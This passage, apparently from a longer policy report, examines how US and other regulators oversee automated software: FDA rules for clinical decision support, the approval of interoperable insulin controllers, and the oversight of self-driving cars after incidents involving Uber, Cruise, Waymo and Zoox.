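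The FDA drafted a new version of its general policy in 1989 but never finalized it. In its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), the agency explains that medical software then became more common, varied and complex, until the draft no longer covered all the issues. The FDA withdrew the draft in 2005 and did not replace it with another general policy. Instead, it classified particular kinds of software, and later said it would focus on those that could endanger a patient if they failed.

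Congress drew a new line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, software for supporting clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so falls outside the FDA's device rules, if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
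2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, and not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion is the closest to the old human intervention test. The 1987 wording required that a competent person be able to intervene. The Act also requires that the software give that person some way to judge whether to intervene.

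### An antibiotic program under the four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on the Act, gives the example of a program that reads a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and suggests one approved antibiotic for the doctor to consider.

The program meets the first criterion because it works from recorded facts, and the second because symptoms and drug history are ordinary medical information. It would fail the first criterion, and so be a device, if it also diagnosed bacterial infections by analysing spectroscopy data, which show how a sample absorbs or emits light.

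The third criterion is harder to meet. The program advises a doctor, as the Act requires, but it names a single drug, and the FDA holds that software fails this criterion if its output is a specific treatment. A list of suitable antibiotics would pass, even with the best one at the top. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, the program remains a device in law, but its maker doesn't have to submit it for review.

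To meet the fourth criterion, the maker should explain in plain language how it developed and tested the program and which data it used. The program should also show the doctor if information about the patient is missing. The doctor needs time to review all this independently. The FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have that time in an emergency, so a program that detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raised an alarm would fail the criterion.

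If the hospital connected the program to a pump and let it start the drug by itself, the program would no longer be recommending anything to anyone. It would fail the third and fourth criteria, however well it explained its choice.

Opaque software can fail the fourth criterion even when the doctor using it has time and training. The guidance describes a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA treats the program as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the record it considers, how the training and test cases were separated, or which variables most influenced its advice. This gives makers of machine-learning software a reason to explain their products, though they can also keep them opaque and submit them for review.

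### Regulated software that moves nothing

A program that outlines a suspicious spot on a scan gives its result to a radiologist, who can look at the same scan and disagree. The program controls no motor, pump or beam, but it is still a device because it analyses a medical image and so fails the first criterion. Software that checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and notifies a doctor when the patient's blood sugar may be low is also a device. The FDA counts a single glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it treats repeated readings as a pattern.

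The FDA's explanation is partly that it had regulated such products for many years before the Act. Scott Gottlieb, then its commissioner, gave a more substantive reason in December 2017 (RAPS, 2017). He said that when software analyses a spinal fluid test to diagnose one of two kinds of meningitis, wrong information can cause significant harm to patients. A doctor given a confident but mistaken diagnosis may choose the wrong treatment, so software can harm patients without controlling a machine.

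So software can come under device regulation without an actuator, and having one isn't enough to bring it under regulation. The FDA's policy on mobile apps gives the example of an app that switches on a light. Although the app has a physical effect, the FDA would regulate it only if the maker promoted it for a medical purpose, such as helping doctors examine patients. The phone's manufacturer would not become a device maker merely because its phone could run the app. Medical purpose brings software under the law, and the four criteria then exclude some of the software that advises professionals.

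The word "competent" in the 1987 policy also still matters. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients remains a device, because the Act's exemption covers only advice to professionals. One example in the FDA's guidance is a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take before a meal. A person must still act on the result, but may not be able to tell when it is wrong and has little time to find out. Insulin controllers, which remove this step, face their own requirements.

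The boundary for consumer products has moved too. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that the FDA had warned Whoop, a maker of fitness wearables, that estimating blood pressure was inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Guidance issued in January 2026 lets such products estimate blood pressure without review if they are non-invasive, are intended only for wellness and do not guide specific medical action, among other conditions. A product's legal status could therefore change without any change to its sensor or calculation.

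The human intervention test in medicine is a poor precedent for making the absence of a person a trigger for regulation. It has served to exempt software from rules that already applied, whereas in a field where software was unregulated, regulators would have to use it to decide which software to regulate.

### Automation bias and the 2026 revision

An exemption for software that a professional reviews is safe only to the extent that the review catches the software's errors. Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The mammography experiment described earlier suggests that competence reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

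The FDA took this objection seriously in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the final version of guidance it had drafted in 2019. It reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept an answer from software when they see only one or are short of time. It therefore held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a single specific answer or supported an urgent decision. Even a risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific answer.

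Industry disliked this reading. McCarty (2026) describes the pushback as record-setting in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), many believed the FDA had gone further than Congress intended. On 6 January 2026 the agency replaced the guidance without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA reissued the document on 29 January and kept the new policy on single recommendations.

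The revision removed the passage about doctors being more likely to accept a single answer and the blanket statement about risk scores. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can now qualify for enforcement discretion, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA doesn't say where the limit lies between these two.

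The FDA still considers automation bias, but it has moved the discussion to the fourth criterion, where it looks at how automated the software is and how quickly the doctor must decide. It also still cites a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings on automation bias in urgent decisions. It has dropped the argument that a single answer is itself a reason for regulation. Commentators disagree about how far the agency has retreated, and JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* overstates the change by treating the agency as having backed away from both automation and urgency as factors.

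That argument had some force. The new policy depends on there being only one clinically appropriate option, and Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide this. A list of inferior alternatives would only waste the doctor's time if the developer is right. But the doctor is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and if the developer is wrong, the program hides the alternatives that might have prompted the doctor to object.

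The FDA still expects a professional to review and finalise many of these recommendations, and it has kept urgent decisions under regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA's oversight of low-risk software had at times been too conservative, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA chose enforcement discretion over a new reading of the Act, so it could resume enforcing its rules against these products if it decided the risk was too great.

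## Insulin controllers: approving the sensor, the software and the pump separately

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Many now wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, connected by software that calculates the dose and commands the pump. The sensor, software and pump may each come from a different company. Since 2019 the FDA has been able to review each part separately, which makes insulin controllers the closest precedent for software that people connect to equipment from other makers.

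### One cycle of an insulin controller

Too much insulin can cause a coma or death from low blood sugar, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes acidic. A pump delivers a slow background flow of insulin, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or bring down high blood sugar.

Tidepool Loop is a controller that runs as an iPhone app. According to the FDA's clearance papers, which the firm Innolitics republishes, the app forecasts glucose up to six hours ahead from recent sensor readings, the insulin already delivered, and the meals and exercise that the user enters. The user works with a health care provider to set a target range, a maximum basal rate and a "glucose safety limit".

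Suppose a user has a target range of 105–115 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre), a safety limit of 75, a normal basal rate of 1 unit of insulin an hour and a maximum of 2.5. One unit lowers this person's glucose by about 50 mg/dL. A simplified cycle would run like this:

1. The sensor reports 180 mg/dL.
2. The app forecasts that, at the normal basal rate, glucose will fall to 160 in six hours and stay above 75 throughout.
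3. The forecast is 50 above the middle of the target range, so the user needs one extra unit. Delivering it over half an hour takes 2 units an hour on top of the normal 1, for a total of 3.
4. That exceeds the maximum, so the app commands 2.5 units an hour. If the reading or any forecast value had been below 75, it would have suspended insulin instead.

The pump delivers about 0.2 units before the app recalculates five minutes later, so a single false reading does little harm. But a sensor that reads too high for hours could cause repeated overdoses, each within the limit.

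The loop is only partly closed. Users of Tidepool Loop must enter meals and confirm every bolus. Control-IQ, a rival controller from the pump maker Tandem, delivers correction boluses automatically and leaves only meal boluses to the user. Both adjust the basal rate without confirmation, and the FDA regulates both under the same rule. Tidepool Loop did not get an exemption like the one in the old human intervention test, even though a person must approve the larger doses.

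### From one fixed system to three classes

The FDA sorts devices by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). Before 2019, according to the FDA announcement of the first interoperable insulin pump, the agency could either clear a pump as a stand-alone class II device or approve it as part of a single, predefined class III system. A patient who replaced the sensor in a predefined system with another company's would be using a combination the agency had not approved. The FDA then created separate classifications for the sensor, the software and the pump.

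| Part | FDA class | First product |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor (21 CFR 862.1355) | Dexcom G6, 2018 |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump (21 CFR 880.5730) | Tandem t:slim X2, February 2019 |
| Software | Interoperable automated glycemic controller (21 CFR 862.1356) | Tandem Control-IQ, December 2019 |

By law, a new type of device starts in class III however low its risk. The FDA can move it to class II if it can write requirements specific to that type, called "special controls", that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Tandem asked for this in July 2019, and the FDA agreed on 13 December. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the classification to the federal code in March 2022. Makers of later devices of this type can use the shorter premarket notification route, as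 AECL did with the Therac-25.

Four sensors, four controllers and four pumps can be combined into 64 different systems, but approving each part separately takes only 12 reviews. A controller's maker must still test it with each device it supports and name those devices on the label, which reduces the saving. Tidepool Loop blocks any pump or sensor that Tidepool hasn't validated.

The FDA also wanted evidence from patients. Its memo on Control-IQ, also on Innolitics, describes a six-month randomized trial of 168 people. The 112 who used the controller increased the time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, while a comparison group with a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but the controller group had 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketosis (a build-up of acids called ketones), compared with two in the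 comparison group, which was half the size.

Two software faults also interrupted the trial. One stopped basal insulin and gave correction boluses when it shouldn't have, so some people received too much insulin. The other wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 people, one of whom developed ketosis. Tandem fixed both with patches. The faults appeared while researchers were watching the users closely, which is good evidence for testing before sale and suggests that laboratory tests alone would have been a weak basis for approval.

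### The special controls

Several of the controls cover communication between the devices. The controller must pair securely with the pump, so that a stranger's device can't command a dose. In June 2019 the FDA warned that certain Medtronic pumps were under recall because of weaknesses in their wireless communication, although it knew of no confirmed injuries, according to AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019).

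The devices must also confirm commands. If a controller orders a bolus and gets no reply, the pump may or may not have delivered it. Repeating the command could double the dose, and dropping it could leave the patient without insulin. The devices must therefore exchange status information, such as the pump's battery level, its remaining insulin and any errors. The controller must keep working safely even if it receives data outside the expected range.

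The maker has to show that treatment stays safe while a link is down and after it reconnects. It must test what happens to a command sent or a blockage alarm raised during the interruption.

The controller must record its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. These records matter more when three companies are involved, because each can blame another's part. Tidepool Loop exceeds this requirement by logging its calculations every five minutes, according to the FDA's decision summary on Innolitics.

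The controller's maker must also have a plan, agreed with the makers of the connected devices, for who handles complaints, investigations and injury reports after sale. The Therac-25 accidents showed the danger of one hospital learning of a fault when others don't. With separate makers, a report could also go to the pump company when the sensor was at fault.

The controller may take glucose readings only from a cleared sensor and send doses only to a cleared pump, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. It needs a safe way to receive software updates, and its maker must show that ordinary users can operate it.

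The rule sets no maximum dose and no time limit for confirming a command. The developer proposes its own specifications, and the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" recurs throughout. This lets the agency accept different designs, such as the 30-minute forecast in Control-IQ and the six-hour forecast in Tidepool Loop. It also means a developer can't tell from the regulation alone whether a product will pass.

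### When the loop has to stop

Switching off a controller isn't necessarily safe. If the pump stops as well, the patient may develop ketoacidosis. If it keeps following the last command, which may have been unusually high, the patient may get an overdose.

The 2023 FDA guidance on closed-loop devices recommends a fallback mode for when the device detects a fault and can't continue normally. In one of the guidance's examples, a drug pump whose sensor has come loose can switch to a preset rate and notify the user, who needs to know why the mode changed and how much drug the patient has received. Before automatic control resumes, the device should ask what treatment the user gave in the meantime. DBLG2, a controller from the French company Diabeloop, similarly returns to a preprogrammed basal pattern if it loses contact with the sensor or pump.

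A fallback that depends on a person works only if that person is ready. The guidance tells makers to consider how long the user will take to react, and warns that people can lose skills when a machine always makes a decision for them. *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) describes the draft version, which called for training that includes failures of the automation, so that users practise taking over.

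Unlike the special controls, the guidance isn't binding. Its only specific recommendation on machine learning is that makers describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also advises them to discuss their test plans with the agency.

### The patients who wrote their own controller

Patients built controllers before the FDA had a class for them. They shared open-source code that linked a glucose monitor to a pump, and the health care publication AJMC reported an estimate that the systems had thousands of users by 2019. The FDA had generally approved the individual components but had not cleared them for use together, according to *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

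On 17 May 2019 the FDA warned patients not to use unauthorized devices, after one person, who survived, needed medical attention for an insulin overdose. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), the patient had an authorized sensor, but an unauthorized device converted its signal into glucose values with its own algorithm. The case is weak evidence against the shared dosing code, because the trouble apparently began with the glucose reading. A controller that calculates correctly can still give an overdose if the reading it receives is wrong, which is a good reason to require a cleared sensor.

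The diabetes charity JDRF was not surprised by the warning, but pointed out that a growing number of people had benefited from do-it-yourself systems and that most people with type 1 diabetes were missing their glucose targets. For patients who were missing their targets, waiting for an approved product also carried a risk.

Tidepool, a nonprofit, decided in 2018 to take a version of the code through FDA review, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. The FDA accepted its submission for review in December 2020, as Tidepool announced, and cleared the app on 23 January 2023. The process took 767 days. In its decision summary, the agency says that Tidepool Loop "was derived from" the community's project, but the clearance covers only Tidepool's version.

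The evidence came from people who were already using the do-it-yourself system or about to start. Of 872 participants, 175 matched the intended users and kept their settings mostly within the ranges Tidepool would allow. Their rate of severe low blood sugar fell from 192 to 42 episodes per 100 person-years, and their time in the healthy range rose from 62% to 70%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The study had no comparison group, and only 26 of the 175 participants accounted for all 84 severe episodes in the three months before it began. People who join a study after an unusually bad period often improve anyway. The FDA noted that participants were mostly white and relatively wealthy and educated, that there were too few adolescents, and that the study was too small to compare rates of serious events. It cleared the app but said it would order a further study once the app was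 on the market.

That study was slow to start. Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their plan for a compatible pump, and Insulet put its resources into its own products. Tidepool Loop was still not on sale in March 2024, when the FDA cleared a related controller, DEKA Loop. The FDA can allow a controller to work with any suitable pump, but the classes don't require pump companies to cooperate.

DEKA, a pump developer, had rewritten Tidepool's software to run inside its own pump. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop, the company ran both versions through about one million simulated days, and they performed equivalently in 99.76% of them. In the rest, tiny rounding differences had pushed a value across a threshold. The FDA accepted these comparisons in place of a new clinical study, which allowed code that began with patients to reach a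 second company's pump. Any weakness in the original study therefore applied to DEKA Loop too, and the agency said it would also order a study of DEKA Loop after it went on sale.

### Approving updates in advance

A maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Tidepool obtained an early exception. The FDA reviewed Tidepool's procedures for adding pumps and sensors, including the tests and passing criteria, and agreed that Tidepool would not need a new submission to add a device that passed.

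A predetermined change control plan applies the same idea to other updates, including updates to software that learns from data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. For example, a company might plan to retrain its glucose-forecasting model once a year on new data and commit to releasing the new version only if it beats the old one on a fixed set of test cases. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the company can make those updates without applying again.

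The FDA issued a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and, as King & Spalding explain, proposed similar plans for devices without AI in August 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) covers the final version, issued in December 2024. The FDA reissued it in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it applies to all three main routes to market, including the one for the highest-risk devices. The guidance is advisory, but section 515C of the federal device law gives an accepted plan legal force.

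Insulin controllers now use these plans. On 19 December 2025 the FDA cleared Diabeloop's DBLG2 together with a plan, according to the letter on Innolitics. DBLG2 has a self-learning module that adjusts its settings to each patient's history. The letter doesn't list the changes the plan permits, so it's unclear from the letter whether they include changes to how the module learns. If Diabeloop departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it must apply again.

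Such plans partly address Sharkey's complaint that requiring a new submission for every modification works poorly for adaptive AI. They help only with changes that a maker can foresee and knows how to test.

### Why insulin suits this approach

An insulin controller does one narrow task, and the FDA clears it for particular patients. Tandem needed a new clearance to offer Control-IQ+ to pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, even though it had not changed the software. The FDA granted that clearance in April 2026. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* describes the supporting trial, which enrolled 91 women. Those using the controller kept it mostly in sleep mode because that mode has a tighter glucose target.

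The task also depends on glucose, which a sensor can measure. Everyone involved can use the same measurement to set a target, test a sensor or compare two versions of the software over a million simulated days. But hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, can make some sensors read too high, which could lead a controller to deliver too much insulin. Tidepool Loop also has no information about insulin that a patient injects separately. Tidepool can warn users about both problems because it knows what the app does and doesn't measure.

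The makers also know some of the limits of safe operation. Control-IQ+, for example, is not for anyone who weighs less than 20 pounds or needs less than five units of insulin a day. When the controller stops, the pump can reasonably fall back to a preset basal rate.

Reviewing parts separately gets harder when more than one controller acts on the same body. The closed-loop guidance gives the example of a device that controls blood pressure with one drug and the depth of anaesthesia with another. Each drug can affect what the other loop controls, so a maker has to study the two loops together even if each works well alone.

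## Automated vehicles: checking before use or correcting afterwards

The FDA must clear an insulin controller before a company can sell it, but a self-driving car in the United States usually needs no federal approval. The manufacturer certifies the car itself, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, intervenes if something goes wrong. The European Union and the UK have chosen to approve the driving software before use. Cars are therefore directly relevant to whether regulators should check software before use or correct it afterwards.

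### A certificate for the car and a licence for the driver

Under a 1966 law, the federal government sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, and car makers certify that their own products comply. NHTSA tests some cars already on sale and can order a recall if a car fails a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The states license drivers after testing their eyesight, knowledge and driving, and can take a licence away from someone who drives dangerously.

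Driving software fell between vehicle certification and driver licensing. The manufacturer certifies the car's brakes but not the software's decisions about when to use them, and no examiner gives the software a driving test. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, put its sensors and computers into ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals, so the cars could still meet every federal standard. Whether anyone checked how the cars drove depended on the state.

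The same standards also hindered cars with no place for a driver. NHTSA spent years examining how 81 of them could apply to new designs. NHTSA (2026) explained in a report to Congress that the lighting standard, for example, refers to where the driver sits, and that its tests involve working the controls by hand. A robotaxi could therefore violate a federal standard by lacking a brake pedal, even though no federal standard required it to stop for a school bus.

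Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, the system drives within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and doesn't need anyone to take over. Regulators call the software and hardware at Level 3 and above an automated driving system.

### Voluntary guidance and the death in Tempe

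NHTSA initially relied on nonbinding guidance for automated vehicles. In September 2016, it asked companies to submit a safety assessment covering 15 topics, such as how a car detects objects and what it does after a fault. It also discussed whether Congress should give it the power to approve automated vehicles before sale. In 2017, it cut the list to 12 topics and stressed that companies didn't have to submit anything.

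States differed on whether companies needed a permit to test automated vehicles. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which didn't require one.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend rules but not make them, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The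 software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in delay, meant to prevent needless braking, held back its response for another second.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled when its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The Volvo system could have backed up Uber's software, as separate circuits did on the Therac-20. Uber instead relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone.

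The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit safety assessments, and evaluate those assessments. It wanted Arizona to require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

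The Tempe crash is fairly good evidence for checking before use. Uber had chosen to disable the emergency braking and put one person in the car, and it could have described both choices in writing. A reviewer might well have asked what would stop the car if that person looked away. A coding error that even Uber didn't know about would have been much harder to find.

### The crash-reporting order

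NHTSA's next major step came in June 2021, when it issued a standing order requiring named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Before that, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency learned of such crashes ad hoc, through press reports, the police or companies that volunteered the information.

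NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective that June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of the original one. They no longer have to report some types of crash that seldom led to follow-up, or file a monthly form when they have had no crashes. Only one company now needs to report each crash. NHTSA says most crashes that were reportable before still are.

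From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. These totals don't show which type of system is safer, since there are far more Level 2 cars on the road and the order doesn't collect mileage. The automation may not have been at fault in many of the crashes. But the reports are evidently useful to investigators. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies helped it open seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

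### Cruise and its permits

The order depends on companies reporting crashes truthfully, and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, left out part of what happened in one. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as an impact from the side and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

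Pulling over was the wrong fallback when a person was under the car, although it is usually sensible after a minor collision. Stopping insulin can likewise be the wrong fallback for a patient.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had also shown its officials a video that ended before the car moved again. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permission to carry passengers. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars for a software fix. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

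California had checked Cruise before use. Less than eight weeks before the collision, the utilities commission had voted to let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. The approval process didn't uncover the fault, and someone would have had to imagine this sequence of events to test for it. But the permit let California act quickly. The DMV took the cars off the road 22 days after the collision by withdrawing permission, whereas NHTSA would normally have had to establish a defect or a violation first.

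### Recalls by remote update

A recall by remote update can reach every car within days or weeks, without a trip to the garage. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told NHTSA that it could resolve any safety concern quickly and completely because it directly controls its fleet.

Tesla carried out one of the largest such recalls in December 2023, when it agreed to update about two million US cars. NHTSA had concluded that Autosteer, a Level 2 feature, didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. The update could be downloaded quickly and added warnings and checks, but fixing the defect still depended on how drivers behaved. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, after about 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

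In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis over a narrower fault. Its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers in at least 16 low-speed collisions, without injuring anyone. Waymo had finished updating the fleet months before it filed the recall, so the filing mainly put the fault and the repair on the public record. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo later recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

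These faults weaken the case for relying on correction alone, because anyone who drives in a city could have predicted them. An examiner with a list of ordinary situations could have tested how the vehicles respond to a stopped school bus.

NHTSA can also press companies to act before a serious crash. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to fix what the agency called a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox then recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars because they might not detect heavy smoke.

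A remote update can also spread a new fault to every car. Yet US car companies generally don't need approval for an update, while medical device makers often do.

### Taking the driver out of the rules

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed a middle course between guidance and compulsory approval. *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, would have set up a voluntary national programme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles. Participating companies would have accepted independent assessment and reporting duties in exchange for possible exemptions from some federal standards.

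NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on 26 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency had hoped to oversee a large share of automated driving through it, but the industry's response suggested that few companies would join. A carmakers' association warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Both objections point to the same weakness, which is that a company whose cars could already operate without the programme had little reason to volunteer for more scrutiny.

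On the day it withdrew AV STEP, the agency proposed changing the brake standard, one of several from which it wants to remove requirements that presume a driver. Cars without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal, but they would still have to stop within the same distance. For these cars, the test would measure that distance from the moment the software sends its braking command. The proposal defines the brake control as the part, such as an actuator, that turns the electronic command into braking force. The system that commands the brakes would also have to be on board, so a company could not build a car that only a distant computer could stop.

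Most of the federal changes are still unfinished.

| Federal measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Crash protection standards adapted to cars without driver's controls | Final since 2022 |
| Crash-reporting order | In force; NHTSA is preparing a proposal to make it a permanent regulation |
| Exemptions for cars built before the exemption takes effect | Interim final rule, announced July 2026 |
| Changes to standards on gear displays, wipers and defrosters, tyre placards and brakes | Proposed between March and June 2026 |
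| Changes to standards on lighting, mirrors, stability control, dashboard controls and sun visors | Planned |
| AV STEP | Withdrawn June 2026 |
| Standards for how well an automated system drives | Early work, with no proposed rule |

The last item would do most to fill the gap. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the other changes to the standards adjust existing requirements and create none for automated driving. NHTSA began work on driving standards in March 2026. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a car must be able to do on the road, and write a test for each. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but Sidley thinks this is unlikely.

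The work is slow because the law requires federal safety standards to be objective. Morrison says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its car complies. That is much easier with a stopping distance than with merging into heavy traffic, where the right action depends on what other drivers do. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards body to gather data for the new standards, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

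### The Zoox exemption

Zoox built a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. It certified the car itself and says it did so in good faith, believing the federal standards allowed such a design. NHTSA disagreed, and in December 2024, after inspecting two of the cars, it reported multiple apparent violations. In August 2025 it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company cover or remove any claim that the cars met all federal standards. NHTSA's letter also barred Zoox from charging fares.

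That month Zoox applied for a commercial exemption. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) lists eight standards from which the company sought partial relief, including those for brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. To qualify, Zoox had to show that the standards prevented it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complied. After 30 days of public comment, NHTSA granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but can't sell them to the public.

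Traditionally, NHTSA attached few conditions to an exemption, and any it did attach applied for the life of the vehicle. The agency found that this didn't work for cars whose software keeps changing. Conditions suited to a few slow cars in one neighbourhood would make little sense once updates had enabled those cars to drive across a whole city. Officials would have had to predict how the software would change to write suitable conditions at the start.

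The Zoox exemption therefore comes with "operational authorizations", which set limits on how the cars may operate. NHTSA issues the first one with the exemption and can issue others later. Suppose an authorization allowed a robotaxi on city streets up to 40 miles an hour. If the company asked to use faster roads and showed that a new version could handle them, NHTSA could raise the limit. If the cars then began to stop in front of fire engines, it could lower the limit again or keep them out of part of the city. The agency can make such changes by public letter, without reopening the exemption.

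Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its cars operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. He was confident that the car's equipment exceeded what the standards require, but said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

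This is probably the best American model so far for software that changes after approval. Officials check beforehand and can then widen or narrow what they permit as evidence comes in. Under a change control plan, the FDA approves specified updates in advance, whereas NHTSA can wait to see how the cars perform before deciding what to allow next.

But NHTSA has this control over Zoox only because the car lacks equipment such as a brake pedal and mirrors. A Waymo car with a steering wheel needs no exemption, so NHTSA has no exemption to attach conditions to, even if nobody ever touches the wheel. NHTSA could lose its control over cars like Zoox's too, because it says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated the old standards. If that happens before driving standards are ready, federal law could allow a car with no controls on the road on its maker's word alone.

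### State permits and Congress

State permits partly fill the gap. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Zoox still needed driverless deployment permits from both agencies after it got its federal exemption, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026).

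State permits can also be narrow. In June 2025 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) gave Zoox temporary permission to run up to 65 vehicles in a specified area, offering only free rides. Capping the fleet limits the harm an unknown fault could cause.

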